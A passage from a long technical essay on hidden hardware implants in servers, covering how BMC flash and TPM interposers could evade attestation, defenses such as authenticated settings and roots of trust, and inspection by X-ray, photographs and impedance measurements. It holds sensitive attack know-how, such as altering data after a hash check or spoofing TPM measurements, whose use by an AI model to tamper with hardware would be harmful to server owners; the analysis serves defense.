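or half a milliwatt, even if the implant could capture all of it without spoiling the signal. The supply is also poorly timed. Hudson's implant does its work in blank flash, where the line stays high and hardly any charging takes place until the implant starts to make changes, so it would have to store energy beforehand.

Lack of power also limits an implant's control over the data. Markettos thought that overriding a flash chip's output would take tens of milliamps. At 3.3 volts, 20 milliamps is 66 milliwatts, more than 100 times the half milliwatt in the calculation above. An implant powered only by the data line cannot supply nearly that much, so Hudson's can interrupt a 1 but cannot force the line to 1.

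Elkins gave up concealment on the board to get a proper power supply and a port designed to accept commands. These let his 5 mm, $2 chip do more than Hudson's much smaller one.

### What powered Hudson's prototype

Hudson's 2018 prototype demonstrated a method of altering data. It demonstrated the two-contact implant only if its FPGA drew all its power from the data line, the hardest part of his design, rather than from an outside supply.

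In the write-up of *Modchips of the State*, Hudson reasons that the implant "must be parasitically powered", and he says much the same in the talk. Both passages explain what the design requires rather than how he powered the FPGA, and he did not say how when the audience member asked about other sources of power.

The other evidence points to an outside supply. The FPGA hung off one side of the board, and Mayersen also mentions external wires. Even low-power FPGAs commonly use several milliwatts when active, well above the half milliwatt estimated here. But some or all of those wires could have carried data or debugging messages, and the half-milliwatt estimate depends on an assumed capacitance. The prototype probably used external power, though Hudson never says so outright, and it does not prove that an implant can run on power from a flash chip's data line.

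A custom chip would need far less power than an FPGA doing the same job, because it would contain only the circuits the attack requires. That makes Hudson's design more plausible than his prototype alone suggests. The design remains a projection, and testing it would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

### Hidden or reliable

As of December 2026, no researcher appears to have published an implant that is disguised as an ordinary part and also works reliably. Later devices have mostly become more reliable by taking up more space and using more connections.

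The interposer in *Hello Again* also had trouble with fast signals. The first board worked against an HP laptop but could not reliably alter commands on a Framework laptop, where the faster bus caused distorted signals and timing errors. The second board used a faster switching chip and left out the voltage-conversion circuit, and it worked well enough to try about 34 PINs a minute. Anyone who opened the laptop would see either board. Hudson described better reliability as a simple matter of engineering. Engineering was all it took here, but a team with full access to the bus still needed two attempts.

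Battering RAM comes closer to being both compact and dependable. The abstract of TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), a talk on the attack, describes memory encryption as "reliably bypassed" with about $50 of custom hardware. KU Leuven adds that an attacker with access to the server's main board could do this "without leaving any trace". That can be true of the server's software, and of the hardware once the attacker has removed the interposer. During the attack, though, the interposer is an extra circuit board under one of the memory modules, and the researchers did not present it as a disguised part.

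The best candidate comes from counterfeit hardware. The added circuit in Counterfeit A was dependable, but it stayed hidden only because nobody had a reason to open the switch. The unidentified chip in Counterfeit B looked as if it belonged there, but it needed a redesigned circuit board, and a $200 budget does not cover that kind of custom manufacturing.

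## When attestation misses an added component

Few owners can open every server they buy, but they can ask each one for an attestation report. Suppose a server returns a report with a valid signature, and every hash in it matches the vendor's expected value. The owner can conclude that the hashed firmware was genuine. To conclude that nobody altered the hardware, the owner also has to assume four things:

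- Every part that could affect the firmware has an identity, and the server checks it. An added chip has no identity, and the server never asks it for one.
- The processor receives exactly what the flash chip stores. An interposer can leave the stored firmware unchanged and alter the data on its way to the processor.
- Data stays the same after the server has checked it. If the processor reads the data a second time, an interposer can supply something different.
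- The measured firmware alone determines how the machine behaves. Settings and commands from a serial console also affect its behavior, and the server may measure neither.

Any of these assumptions can be wrong even if every hash in the report is accurate. The report can also be false if an attacker alters the measurements on their way to the TPM, which requires a different remedy.

### Parts without an identity

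Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed more than fifty attacks on circuit boards to see which ones cryptography could have stopped. They start from the fact that cryptography protects an exchange only if both sides can take part. Two processors can each verify that the other holds a secret key, and a processor can check a signature on data from a memory chip. But a processor cannot cryptographically authenticate a push-button or an analog circuit, because neither can compute a response.

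Hudson's implant replaces a resistor, which the server would not query. Giving the flash chip and the BMC identities would not expose the implant, because both chips could prove they were genuine while it passed their messages along unchanged. To detect it, the BMC would have to authenticate the data it receives as well as the chip that sent it.

Servers often fail to check even the parts that could identify themselves. *PA-Boot* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) notes that secure boot on a machine with several processors trusts the additional processors, and the connections between processors, by default. An attacker could swap in a malicious processor or put an interposer on one of those connections. In the paper's protocol, the first processor authenticates the others at start-up and encrypts its traffic with them. The design is supported by computer-checked proofs, and in simulation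 it made Linux take about 5% longer to boot. However, the protocol assumes that something else authenticates the first processor, and the paper suggests the BMC as one candidate. On a server with an implant like Hudson's, the attacker might already control the BMC.

### What a hash of the flash chip covers

Some servers have a separate root of trust that inspects firmware before the main chips start. Google's Titan works this way. Consider a server that uses such a chip to protect its BMC and divides its flash chip as OpenBMC does. It would start like this:

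1. When power arrives, the root of trust holds the BMC in reset so that it cannot run.
2. The root of trust reads the bootloader, the kernel and the read-only file system from the flash chip and hashes them.
3. It compares the hashes with approved values and keeps them for a later attestation report. If one is wrong, the BMC stays in reset.
4. If all are right, the root of trust releases the BMC, which reads the flash chip for itself and starts.

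The three hashed areas total 28,544 KiB, or 87% of the chip. The other 4,224 KiB hold the bootloader's settings and the writable area, whose contents legitimately differ between servers.

The report is strong evidence of what the hashed 87% of the chip contained when the root of trust read it in step 2. But the BMC runs the data from its own read in step 4, and an interposer can change that data before it reaches the BMC.

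| Change | Does the hash reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone rewrites the kernel in the flash chip | Yes |
| An interposer alters the kernel on its way to the BMC | No, though secure boot in the BMC might stop it |
| Someone stores a malicious script in the writable area | No |
| An interposer inserts a script among the settings on their way to the BMC | No |
| A chip types commands on the serial console | No |
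| An added chip sits on the bus and waits | No |

Hudson notes in *Modchips of the State* that technicians who read a flash chip with an external programmer also find nothing, because the implant has not changed the chip's contents and is not activated by the programmer, which reads the chip in a different pattern from the BMC. Some high-security sites replace their flash chips with ones they have programmed themselves, but this would not remove the implant.

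A root of trust faces much the same problem as the technician, although Hudson did not test his implant against one. Even if the root of trust's reads passed through the implant, it would probably find nothing wrong, because the implant leaves the program areas alone and acts on the settings, for which the root of trust has no expected value.

The root of trust could instead sit permanently between the flash chip and the BMC, inspecting every read. That would remove the unsupervised second read, but an attacker could still place an implant on the wire between the root of trust and the BMC.

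The draft *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that publishes the TPM standards, treats an external root of trust as an obstacle for remote attackers but assumes that an attacker with physical access can bypass it. On that view, chips such as Titan and Microsoft's Cerberus defend well against malicious firmware but poorly against an added component.

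Hudson recommends NIST SP 800-193, the guidelines that Cerberus follows, because they encourage designers to treat a server as a network of parts that do not trust one another. He also warns that most of them rely on a device such as a TPM, which has an exposed bus of its own.

### Checking the copy that will run

Secure boot inside the BMC catches some tampering that an external root of trust misses, because the BMC checks the data that reaches it. Wood therefore expected secure boot to stop a simple interposer, unless the BMC read the firmware once to check it and again to run it. The interposer could then alter the second read, as the added circuit in the counterfeit Cisco switches did.

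The remedy is to read the data into the processor once, check the signature on that stored copy, and run the same copy. ASPEED's AST2600 does this with its first loader, which is small enough to fit in the chip's internal memory. An interposer can then alter the loader only during that single read, and any change will fail the check. Harrison and colleagues stress that the implant's size and position make no difference to this defense, so it works equally well against a fingernail-sized chip and one hidden between the layers of the board.

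Larger pieces of firmware are harder to protect. The BMC usually has to load a kernel into separate memory chips, and Battering RAM showed that an interposer can interfere there too. A file system of more than 20 MB may stay in flash, with the BMC reading parts of it as needed. A single check at start-up would miss any later changes to that data, which the BMC might read again weeks afterward. A better design checks each block against a signed set of hashes every time the BMC reads it.

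Microsoft's game consoles show that these defenses can work, and also how long it can take to get them right. Harrison and colleagues trace the history:

- The original Xbox sent its first start-up code across the circuit board, along with the key that decrypted the next stage. Microsoft assumed that the connection was too fast for amateurs to monitor, but hackers captured both.
- The Xbox 360 kept its first code inside the processor and checked the next stage in internal memory. Attackers then found that a very short pulse on the reset line could make a failed comparison look like a success. Microsoft tried several fixes before a final revision of the board stopped the attack.
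- The Xbox One treats every signal from outside its main chip with suspicion. When they wrote, Harrison and colleagues knew of no modchip that worked on it.

Modchips enabled piracy, so Microsoft had strong commercial reasons to keep defending against them, and it could order custom processors. A server maker that buys a standard BMC has to rely on whatever protections the chip's designer included.

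### Settings that the vendor cannot sign

When an audience member asked Hudson about signed firmware, he replied that signing "solves a lot of the issues" but usually does not cover everything. On a modern BMC, the vendor would probably sign the bootloader, the kernel and perhaps the root file system. That would leave the settings area unsigned, so he expected his attack to work on a signed BMC too.

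Hudson is right that ordinary signature checks would not stop the implant he demonstrated, because it changed no program code and only made a new file appear among the settings. Harrison and colleagues list his implant among the attacks that these checks would prevent, but they describe a different version, in which the implant places code in blank flash and alters an instruction in the genuine program so that it jumps to that code. Signature checks would catch the altered instruction.

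Their general advice does suggest a solution, because a processor can authenticate data it wrote itself. The BMC could use a secret key to add a keyed checksum to every settings record, and the vendor would not need to know the contents in advance. Hudson's implant can reproduce JFFS2's ordinary checksums, but it could not produce a keyed one without the BMC's key.

An attacker could still replay old data. Earlier settings carry valid checksums from the same BMC, so an interposer that recorded them could restore a password the owner has since changed. To detect this, the BMC needs a reliable record of which version is newest. Some recent flash chips provide one through a counter that should only go up and that responds only to commands authenticated with a secret key.

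*Hello Again*, which researchers at the Technical University of Berlin published in November 2026, was the first public security analysis of these counters in ordinary computers. Many laptops and desktops have a firmware TPM, which runs inside the processor and keeps its records, including the number of wrong PINs entered, in the computer's flash chip. Encryption prevents an attacker from editing those records, and the counter should prevent the attacker from restoring an earlier copy. The researchers found that disturbing the supply voltage could make Winbond's flash chips leak the secret key, and that AMD's processors did not verify that the counter had gone up. Either flaw let them undo the count of wrong guesses. Windows normally allows one more guess every ten minutes after a lockout, so trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs should take 69 days, but their setup needed at most 40 hours. None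 of the companies had committed to fixing the underlying flaws, although Microsoft raised its recommended minimum PIN length to six digits.

Although the study did not include any BMCs, it is relevant to them because a BMC that authenticated its own settings would need the same protection against replay. Counters do stop the simplest form of the attack, in which an attacker copies old contents back into the flash chip. Every tested Intel and AMD processor that used counters resisted it. The successful attacks on those machines also needed an interposer or a voltage disturbance.

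Another option is to measure the settings and include their hash in the attestation report. If the BMC hashes the files it has received before it runs any of them, Hudson's script changes the hash. A root of trust that reads the flash chip will not find the script, because the script is not stored there.

The difficulty is knowing what hash to expect. A genuine kernel has the same hash on 10,000 servers, but each server may have different settings, and each authorized change to them produces a new hash. Harrison and colleagues note that lists of expected values already become unwieldy for ordinary start-up software, which comes in many versions.

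A BMC maker could avoid much of this work by never running programs from the settings area. Hudson's attack worked because the Supermicro firmware ran a network configuration file as a script. If the firmware had only read addresses from that file, an implant could still have changed them but would have needed another flaw to run code.

### Protecting the path to the TPM

All these measures assume that the TPM receives accurate hashes. The TPM records the hashes that the processor sends it, usually over another exposed bus, and does not inspect the firmware itself.

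*TPM Genie* (Boone, 2018) describes an interposer that NCC Group built for the bus between a computer and its TPM. It can replace the hash of altered firmware with the hash of the genuine version, so that the TPM puts a valid signature on a false report. It can also replace the TPM's random numbers with predictable ones, which would weaken the computer's encryption. TPMs often sit on small plug-in cards, and Boone thought that a practiced attacker could insert an interposer in seconds. The TPM standard already included a way to authenticate commands, but it was optional for recording measurements, and the developers whose software Boone examined had generally left it out.

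Linux has since adopted some of this protection. *TPM Security*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes how the kernel can use keyed checksums to detect changes to its exchanges with the TPM. The kernel can also compare a value derived from the TPM with one passed on by an earlier boot stage, and a difference would reveal tampering. SoCal Linux Expo (2026) listed a March talk on these defenses and described them as newly added to Linux. They help only once a genuine Linux kernel is running, so firmware that starts earlier has to protect its own measurements.

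Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025), in *Not Discrete Enough*, showed that protecting the messages is not enough if an attacker can reset the TPM separately. On a laptop and a workstation, they reset the TPM while the rest of the machine kept running their own copy of Linux. They then sent it the measurements of a normal Windows start, and it released the key to the encrypted disk. The attack used a weakness over 20 years old and took less than ten minutes of physical access. Encrypting the bus would not have helped, because their software could have set up a properly encrypted session with the newly reset TPM.

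Werling and colleagues recommend putting the TPM inside the main processor or chipset, where an attacker cannot easily reach the connection. They also recommend requiring a PIN or password before the TPM releases a disk key. A year later, in *Hello Again*, Werling and other researchers exposed a drawback of the first recommendation. A TPM inside the processor may have no permanent storage of its own, so it depends on the external flash chip and the bus that leads to it, which makes that bus more important to protect.

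The Trusted Computing Group's May 2026 draft keeps the separate TPM and adds a root of trust inside the processor's package, for both BMCs and host processors. The root of trust measures the earliest firmware and derives a secret key from the result, so different firmware produces a different key. The firmware uses this key to open an authenticated session with the TPM, and the root of trust records which TPM responded. A remote checker then examines evidence from both chips.

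This would defeat TPM Genie in several ways. If an interposer dropped or replaced a measurement, the session would reveal the interference. If it diverted the measurements to a second TPM, the evidence would contain that TPM's key. If an attacker made the processor start from altered firmware, the built-in root of trust would record a different hash without sending it over a bus the attacker could reach.

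Caliptra, an open-source design begun by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is a built-in root of trust of this general kind. A chip designer has to include it in a processor's design, so an owner cannot add it to a server already in use. The rest of the scheme was also unfinished in May 2026, when the draft was open for public comment and carried a warning not to design products from it. The draft excludes attacks on the contents of memory, and an owner would still need a way to check settings that the early firmware does not measure.

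According to the draft, some servers already have a programmable chip between the processor and the TPM, which the manufacturer put there for ordinary reasons. An attacker who gained remote access to that chip could use it as an interposer without opening the case or adding a part that an inspector could find.

### Closing the console

A serial console bypasses all the protections on the flash and TPM buses, and the TPM still receives accurate measurements. Harrison and colleagues treat the consoles that Hudson and Elkins found as examples of a single design mistake, trusting a device because it is physically connected. They consider this policy sensible if a locked room is enough to keep attackers out, but it fails once an attacker can leave a chip inside the case.

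Makers can require a login on the console or disable it before shipping. In 2018, Wood already counted authenticated debugging among the basic requirements for a secure device. A password alone may not stop an implant on the console's wires, because the implant could wait for a technician to log in and then send its own commands. An encrypted session, like those administrators use over a network, would prevent this because the implant could not produce valid messages without the session's key.

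A BMC could also make console logins visible in the attestation report by recording each one in the TPM before accepting any commands, much as the AST2600's first loader can record how its repair jumper was set. An implant that logged in at every start would add an entry each time and could not erase it. The owner could then compare the entries with the dates of maintenance visits.

### Whether the demonstrations faced attestation

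Neither Hudson nor Elkins appears to have tested an implant against attestation. Hudson mentions a kernel checksum in the Supermicro firmware but no step that reports hashes to a remote party, and he ran his live demonstration in an emulator. He also quotes Yigal Edery, who managed security for Microsoft's Azure cloud service, as calling BMCs "typically unsecure with no protection, no detection and no recovery". Hudson's implant almost certainly had no attestation to evade, and Elkins's firewall showed no sign of attestation either.

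The claim that such implants are invisible to attestation therefore rests on how they work, and nobody has demonstrated it with either device. How convincing it is depends on the design of the check:

| Device | Checks on the target | Why a correct report could miss it | What could reveal or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hudson's implant | Checksums | The stored firmware is unchanged, and the new script arrives with unmeasured settings | The BMC authenticates or hashes its settings before using them |
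| Elkins's implant | No secure boot, no sign of attestation | The implant uses the console, and the software is unchanged | The firewall measures its settings, records console logins or restricts password recovery |
| Added circuit in Counterfeit A | Secure boot | The data changes after the check | The coprocessor checks and runs the same copy of its software |

The target doesn't check the identity of any of the three added parts, but each has to change something to be useful, and a well-designed check could detect that change. Hudson's implant would probably go undetected if a separate chip hashes the stored firmware, but probably not if the BMC hashes everything it receives. Elkins's implant can stay hidden only as long as nobody measures the settings, because the new account is stored there.

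The counterfeit switches provide the only evidence from equipment in real use. In Counterfeit A, the stored main software had the correct hash, and anyone who relied on that hash would have been wrong about which software was running. But an independent root of trust that hashed the whole flash chip could have detected the modified bootloader that the added circuit depended on.

TPM Genie comes closest to directly demonstrating that an added component can deceive attestation. It falsifies the measurements, whereas Hudson's implant would leave them accurate and act on something they do not cover. A server with an authenticated connection to its TPM could resist TPM Genie and still run Hudson's script.

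## Finding an added component by physical inspection

An implant can evade every check on a server's firmware, but it still takes up space on the board, so someone who opens the case can look for it. Whether they find it depends on where they look and what they can compare the board with.

### Both sides of the implant

Hudson's implant does not change the flash chip's contents. An investigator therefore cannot find it by reading the chip, which is the easiest place to start, or remove it by replacing the chip. *Modchips of the State* explains why recording the installed chip's output with a logic analyzer while the BMC starts also fails. The implant sits between the flash chip and the BMC, so an analyzer attached near the chip records the data before the implant alters it.

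An analyzer attached to the BMC's own contacts would record the altered data, but only if the implant acted during the recording, which Hudson's prototype usually failed to do. The contacts are also much harder to reach than the exposed pins of a flash chip, because they are small balls of solder between the BMC and the board.

Reading the flash chip is still worthwhile because it can expose malicious firmware, as it did with the modified bootloader in Counterfeit A. However, River Loop Security (2018), a firm that examined Supermicro boards after Bloomberg's article, found that memory contents often differed from the published firmware for innocent reasons, such as stored settings. The firm had to write its own software to separate changed code from changed configuration data.

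### Checks in the factory

A board factory has the design files, the best reference for checking a board. Hudson visited a circuit-board manufacturer in Guangzhou and an assembly plant in Shenzhen, neither of them Supermicro's, to see what an attacker would have to get past.

A circuit board starts as separate layers. A machine scans each bare layer and compares it with the design file, so an extra track or drilled hole would show up. Workers then press the layers together. They normally do no soldering at this stage, so anyone burying a chip between the layers would need tools that looked out of place. The board then goes through an electrical test, in which moving probes or a fixed "bed of nails" touch points across it to check which ones are connected. The board would fail if a buried part changed any connection, unless the attacker had also altered the test equipment or its software.

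These checks work well against buried chips and extra wiring. They would not find an implant like Hudson's, which needs no new tracks or holes and replaces a part that workers solder on later. They would also pass a board that matched an altered design file. The checks end before the board ships, so the buyer has to find any change made during an interdiction.

### The teardown of Supermicro's boards

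X-rays show the inside of a finished board. Hudson expects them to reveal a chip between the layers, or an active part (one containing a working circuit) disguised as a passive one such as a resistor. They might not distinguish a genuine chip from a counterfeit with different circuits in the same package.

Sophia d'Antoine and her colleagues at River Loop Security examined Supermicro boards to check Bloomberg's claims. They had no schematic, so they had to work out what each part was for. They removed the cases and metal shields, scanned the boards in high definition and followed the tracks with electrical probes. They looked for any part that joined components with no reason to be connected, and X-rayed some areas to trace hidden wiring and rule out buried parts. They found no suspicious chips.

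They did find oddities, which Hudson describes in *Modchips of the State*. In places, the labels printed on the board did not match the parts installed there. One unexpected component sat on a test pad, a contact meant for measuring equipment. An X-ray showed that it was an inductor, an ordinary passive component.

Such false alarms are hard to avoid because manufacturers often use one board design for several products, and the cheaper versions have empty pads where the optional parts would go. Spare pads also let a factory switch to whichever compatible part is cheap or in stock. Two genuine boards of the same model can therefore carry different parts, and an outsider cannot tell an optional part from an added one just by looking.

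In a talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference, FitzPatrick (2018) reviewed the supposed signs of an implant that people worried by Bloomberg's articles were looking for. Parts the size of a grain of rice and metal housings on Ethernet sockets are normal on modern boards. Differences between a board and its schematic are also normal, because manufacturers keep making small engineering changes.

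*The Secret Life of Supply Chains* (d'Antoine, 2022) describes the limits of X-rays. A view from above does not show an extra chip stacked inside another chip's package. A side view probably would, but inspectors have to take the part off the board to get one. d'Antoine also says that telling active parts from passive ones by X-ray is destructive because it requires removing components. X-rays can expose a disguised part, as Hudson says, but inspectors may have to ruin the board to get a clear enough image.

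Physical inspection is slow. In one assessment of boards whose maker d'Antoine does not name, her team took about 500 X-ray images of each board for an overview and about 450 more to examine its communications ports. Inspectors with 10 to 15 years of experience analyzed every image twice. At two minutes per reading, the roughly 1,900 readings for each board would take about 63 hours. Her slides count about 76 presumed-active parts on each motherboard, but that count would not include the resistor that Hudson's implant replaces, because resistors are passive.

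### Automatic comparison of photographs

Software can do the visual part of this work much faster. *Secure Hardware Assurance Using Visual AI and Deep Learning on AOI Imaging* (Weiss, 2025) describes a system that checks a board in less than a second, using photographs that many production lines already take. It locates every visible component, outlines its body and solder pads, and compares the result with a layout learned from 20 to 100 reference boards.

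On production boards, the system flagged an added wire and a part soldered on top of another chip. It also flagged a Vishay component that the factory's records attributed to Panasonic. A supplier's labeling error caused this mismatch, which was much like those in the Supermicro teardown.

Weiss, an employee of the inspection company Cybord.ai, reports an accuracy above 99.3%, with a false alarm rate below 0.5% and fewer than 1% of anomalies missed. The paper does not give the number of tampered boards or the size of the smallest added part. It also does not specify whether the rates apply to boards or to individual components. A false alarm rate of 0.5% per board would give an owner of 10,000 servers about 50 false alarms to investigate, while the same rate per component would give about five on a single server board with 1,000 parts.

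Photographs show only the outer surfaces of the board and its components, so they probably wouldn't reveal an implant between the board's layers or one that looked exactly like the resistor it replaced.

### Electrical fingerprints

Electrical measurements can detect parts that are hidden from a camera. They are usually made on the board's power network, which consists of the regulators, capacitors and copper that supply every chip. An instrument sends a weak alternating signal into the network at many frequencies and measures what comes back. The result is a curve of the network's impedance (its opposition to alternating current) at each frequency, and an added part changes that curve.

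*There's Waldo* (2025) reports a classifier that recognized tampering from such curves with 96.7% accuracy. The method also shows which frequencies led to each verdict, which could help an investigator identify the altered component. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) applies a related idea to single microcontrollers before assembly. Its software learns how much power genuine chips draw during a standard task and flags any that differ. This could catch a counterfeit chip, but not a part added to the board later.

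The fullest tests on boards are older. Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *PDNPulse*, chose as one of their added parts the ATtiny85, the type of chip in Elkins's firewall implant. A part with capacitance C and inductance L disturbs the curve most strongly near its resonant frequency,

f = 1 / (2π√(LC)).

Modeling the chip with a capacitance of 0.9 nanofarads and an inductance of 21 nanohenries gives a resonant frequency of about 37 MHz. On the test boards, connecting the chip produced a dip in the curve at about 30 MHz, reasonably close to the modeled value. The method detected the chip every time on four boards, with no false alarms.

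A further experiment used ten purpose-built copies of the Arduino Due, a hobbyist computer board, five genuine and five altered by hiding several small chips on each. Measuring at a single point classified between 62% and 91% of comparisons correctly, depending on the point. Measuring at four or more points produced no errors. With only five genuine boards, however, a method that raises no false alarms could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 45%.

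A test on seven PC motherboards shows how easily the method might raise a false alarm. The boards were all genuine but came from two production lines, and the researchers treated one line's boards as counterfeit to see whether the measurements could tell them apart. The measurements separated the two lines perfectly because the lines used different models of one transistor. An owner with reference boards from only one line would therefore have had good reason to suspect boards from the other.

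Results were similar for another product, the PYNQ-Z2 development board. Two genuine boards with main chips made in different weeks differed more from each other than one of them did from a board with a recycled chip. Zhu and colleagues recommend collecting reference boards from several batches. A manufacturer could do that easily, but a customer with one suspicious server probably could not.

In *Parasitic Circus*, Safa, Schaumont and Tajik (2024) tried to detect tampering without a reference board. They simulated the impedance curve from the design files and compared it with measurements of a real board that had room for 242 components. They added capacitors in stages to imitate tampering and scored the distance between each measured curve and each simulated one, with lower scores for closer matches.

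In five of the six configurations, the measured board was closest to the correct simulation. The exception was the board with seven capacitors, which had a difference score of 170 against its own simulation but only 60 against the simulation with five. An owner who expected five capacitors might therefore have dismissed the two extra ones as ordinary variation. In one respect, the test was also easier than detecting an ATtiny85, because even the smallest capacitors had more than 100 times the capacitance in Zhu and colleagues' model of that chip.

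| Test | Boards | Change to detect | Result | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss, photographs | Number of tampered boards not given | Added, missing, swapped or stacked parts | Under 1% missed, under 0.5% false alarms | 20 to 100 boards |
| Zhu and colleagues, test board | 4 | One ATtiny85 | None missed, no false alarms | The same boards with the chip disconnected |
| Zhu and colleagues, Arduino Due | 5 genuine, 5 altered | Several small chips | None missed, no false alarms with enough measuring points | Genuine boards |
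| Zhu and colleagues, PC motherboard | 4 from one line, 3 from another | One transistor of a different model | All separated, though all were genuine | Boards from one line |
| Safa and colleagues | 1 board in 6 configurations | Up to 9 capacitors | 5 of 6 closest to the correct simulation | Design files |

None of these tests involved a server board or a part as small as Hudson's resistor. In simulations, Zhu and colleagues detected a chip in a package measuring 2.6 by 2.9 mm, about six times the resistor's area, and electrical disturbances weaker than the chip's. But they assume that an implant draws power from the power network. They accept that a part powered by a data line could avoid detection, and add that nobody had reported such an attack, although Hudson had described that design in 2018.

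Harrison and colleagues say that researchers test almost every detection method on different examples and have rarely measured how subtle a realistic implant can be. The high scores are therefore hard to compare, and even harder to apply to an attacker trying to avoid detection. *SenTrojan* (2026) also describes board security as less explored than chip security.

### Open and secret board designs

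River Loop's engineers had to reconstruct the wiring by hand because Supermicro keeps its designs secret. The company says this secrecy protects against added parts, but Hudson argues in *Modchips of the State* that openness would make servers safer. The Open Compute Project publishes schematics, parts lists and board manufacturing files for data center hardware. Customers can use these files to check that a server matches its design and has no added parts. Simulations by Safa and colleagues suggest that an owner could also use the files to calculate an electrical reference without needing a trusted board.

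Secrecy is a weak defense against a part added between two standard chips, though it makes some attacks more expensive, as it presumably did for the makers of Counterfeit B. Supermicro's other safeguard, comparing each contractor's work with the rest of the design, would work just as well if the design were public.

For the implants that researchers have demonstrated, keeping a board's design secret hinders the owner more than the attacker. A published design would not show the owner what is inside each chip's package, and it would have to match the exact revision of the board. Large customers may be able to get what they need privately. FitzPatrick's *Do I Have a Hardware Implant?* advises them to use their buying power to obtain the most detailed documentation the vendor will give. Smaller customers lack that leverage, so they have more to gain from published designs, if they can afford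 to have someone check a board against them.

### When to take a server apart

Wood advises against detailed forensic examination of hardware that shows no symptoms, because it would probably be inconclusive and would cost too much. He would call in a forensics team only for a server that looks different from the others, behaves strangely or produces unknown network traffic.

FitzPatrick, who teaches hardware security, gives much the same advice. He expects the alternative, a thorough assessment, to cost six or perhaps seven figures and destroy the board. The inspectors would first list every component and compare the list with the vendor's documentation. They would then investigate unexplained wires and extra parts, X-ray the whole board, and analyze the remaining components one by one. He estimates that a server board has about 10 parts with firmware, 100 active parts and 1,000 passive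 ones, and he insists that a thorough assessment includes the passive ones. Since nobody had published a description of a real implant, the inspectors would not know what to look for.

A clean result would also apply to only one board. River Loop warned that it provides no certainty about the next ten thousand from the same production line. Suppose an attacker has altered 10 of a company's 10,000 servers. If the company takes 20 apart at random, it has about a 2% chance of picking at least one altered server. To raise that chance to 95%, it would have to destroy about 2,600. Random teardowns make more sense against an implant added to every board at the factory, because any board chosen would contain it.

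Wood recommends that companies that build products run random audits using quicker techniques such as automated photography, X-rays, radio measurements and precise weighing. These audits also help with quality control and make it harder for an attacker to hide a part. No single technique is sufficient by itself. River Loop repeats an online forum story about a credit card company that weighed every device it received and found this was not enough.

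Monitoring the network is the cheapest way for most owners to notice a symptom. Wood thinks traffic to an attacker's server is probably the easiest sign to detect. A monitor outside Elkins's firewall could record its ping, for example. In Light Blue Touchpaper, Markettos suggested that blocking the BMC's traffic with a firewall might stop a simple implant, though he doubted many owners of an affected board would want to take that risk.

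A more capable implant could avoid the BMC's network port. Hudson points out that an attacker could use the BMC to run code on the host and send stolen data out with the server's normal traffic. Someone who monitored only the BMC's connection would see nothing unusual.

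## Whether cheap demonstrations imply a likely attack

Wood's advice to leave a server closed unless it shows symptoms is sound only if implants are rare. The demonstrations might suggest otherwise, by an argument in four steps:

1. A small added chip can take control of a server or a firewall.
2. Such a chip costs little.
3. It survives the checks that owners usually make.
4. Capable attackers will therefore use one.

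Aitel's half-joking rule, that a state-level attacker is already doing whatever is possible, jumps straight from the first step to the last.

### From possible to worthwhile

The first step of the argument is true in a limited sense. Hudson's implant printed a message, and Elkins's created an account. A spy would also have to get the chip into the right machine, send it instructions and bring data out without anyone noticing. *Exorcising the Ghost in the Machine*, a NolaCon talk, criticizes most descriptions of supply-chain attacks for leaving out the steps that make an implant useful to an attacker.

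The second step is true of the parts, but attackers do not choose a method by the price of its parts. A rough way to write down what a method is worth to them is

net value = p × V − C − q × L,

where p is the chance that the method works, V is the value of the access, C is the cost of the whole operation, q is the chance of discovery and L is the damage that discovery would do to the attacker. Suppose that access to one server is worth $5 million to an intelligence agency, and that an implant would work 80% of the time and a network attack 70%. The implant's better odds are worth $500,000. Whether the chip costs $2 or $30,000 hardly affects the choice, which depends far more on the cost of intercepting a shipment and the consequences of getting caught.

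A low price matters more to attackers with little money. But they still need physical access to the inside of the machine, and someone who has it can often get what they want in one visit without leaving an implant.

Nobody appears to have tested either implant against attestation, so the third step is an inference. That inference would not hold for a server that authenticates its settings and protects its consoles.

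Even if the first three steps held for every server, the fourth would not follow, because an attacker would also have to prefer the implant to every other way in, and BMCs have many others.

### Taking over a BMC without touching it

HD Moore founded runZero, a company that finds and identifies devices on networks. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, he presented new flaws in BMCs, along with a scan showing that old ones were still common. Many of them concern IPMI, a protocol administrators have long used to manage servers through the BMC. One weakness, public since 2013, is part of the protocol's design. A BMC sends a value calculated from an account's password to anyone who requests it, and an attacker can then guess the password offline for as long as it takes.

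TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) reported more than a dozen new vulnerabilities and more than 86,000 BMCs exposed to the public internet. Moore's own slides give different numbers, and two of the slides disagree slightly with each other:

| Measure | TechSpot | Moore's slides |
|---|---|---|
| BMCs on the public internet | More than 86,000 | 83,659 or 82,455 |
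| Public devices that give out a password value | As many as 75,000 | 24,129 or 23,288 |
| Public devices with a critical flaw | 54% of the BMCs, or about 46,000 | 28,532 |
| BMCs scanned inside corporate networks | 126,761 | 130,430 |
| Internal devices with a critical flaw | Nearly 29% | 37,493, or 29% |

The two accounts roughly agree on how many BMCs are exposed and on conditions inside companies. They differ by a factor of three on the password weakness. The press figures may come from an earlier version of the scan, or from before Moore set aside 27,796 hosts that he classified as decoys, but neither account explains the gap. His slides are the better source because they show how he arrived at the totals.

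The company's other pages do not settle the matter. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* names eight affected product lines, including OpenBMC, Supermicro, HPE and Dell, but gives no count of exposed machines. runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp*, which advertised the talk beforehand, mentions a scan of over 140,000 devices and reports that three in four internet-facing IPMI hosts leak passwords and system data. In the slides, 59% of the hosts that answered IPMI gave out a password value.

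"More than a dozen" new flaws also understates the total if it refers to everything the project found. Moore counts 123 confirmed findings, nine of them critical, across 31 vendors, though some concern power equipment and serial-console servers rather than BMCs. Most require a valid login. The serious exceptions are four chains of flaws in three vendors' software that let an attacker without a password become an administrator. Including the new findings raises the share of management devices that an attacker could exploit without a password from 2% to 23% on the public internet and from 8% to 29% inside companies.

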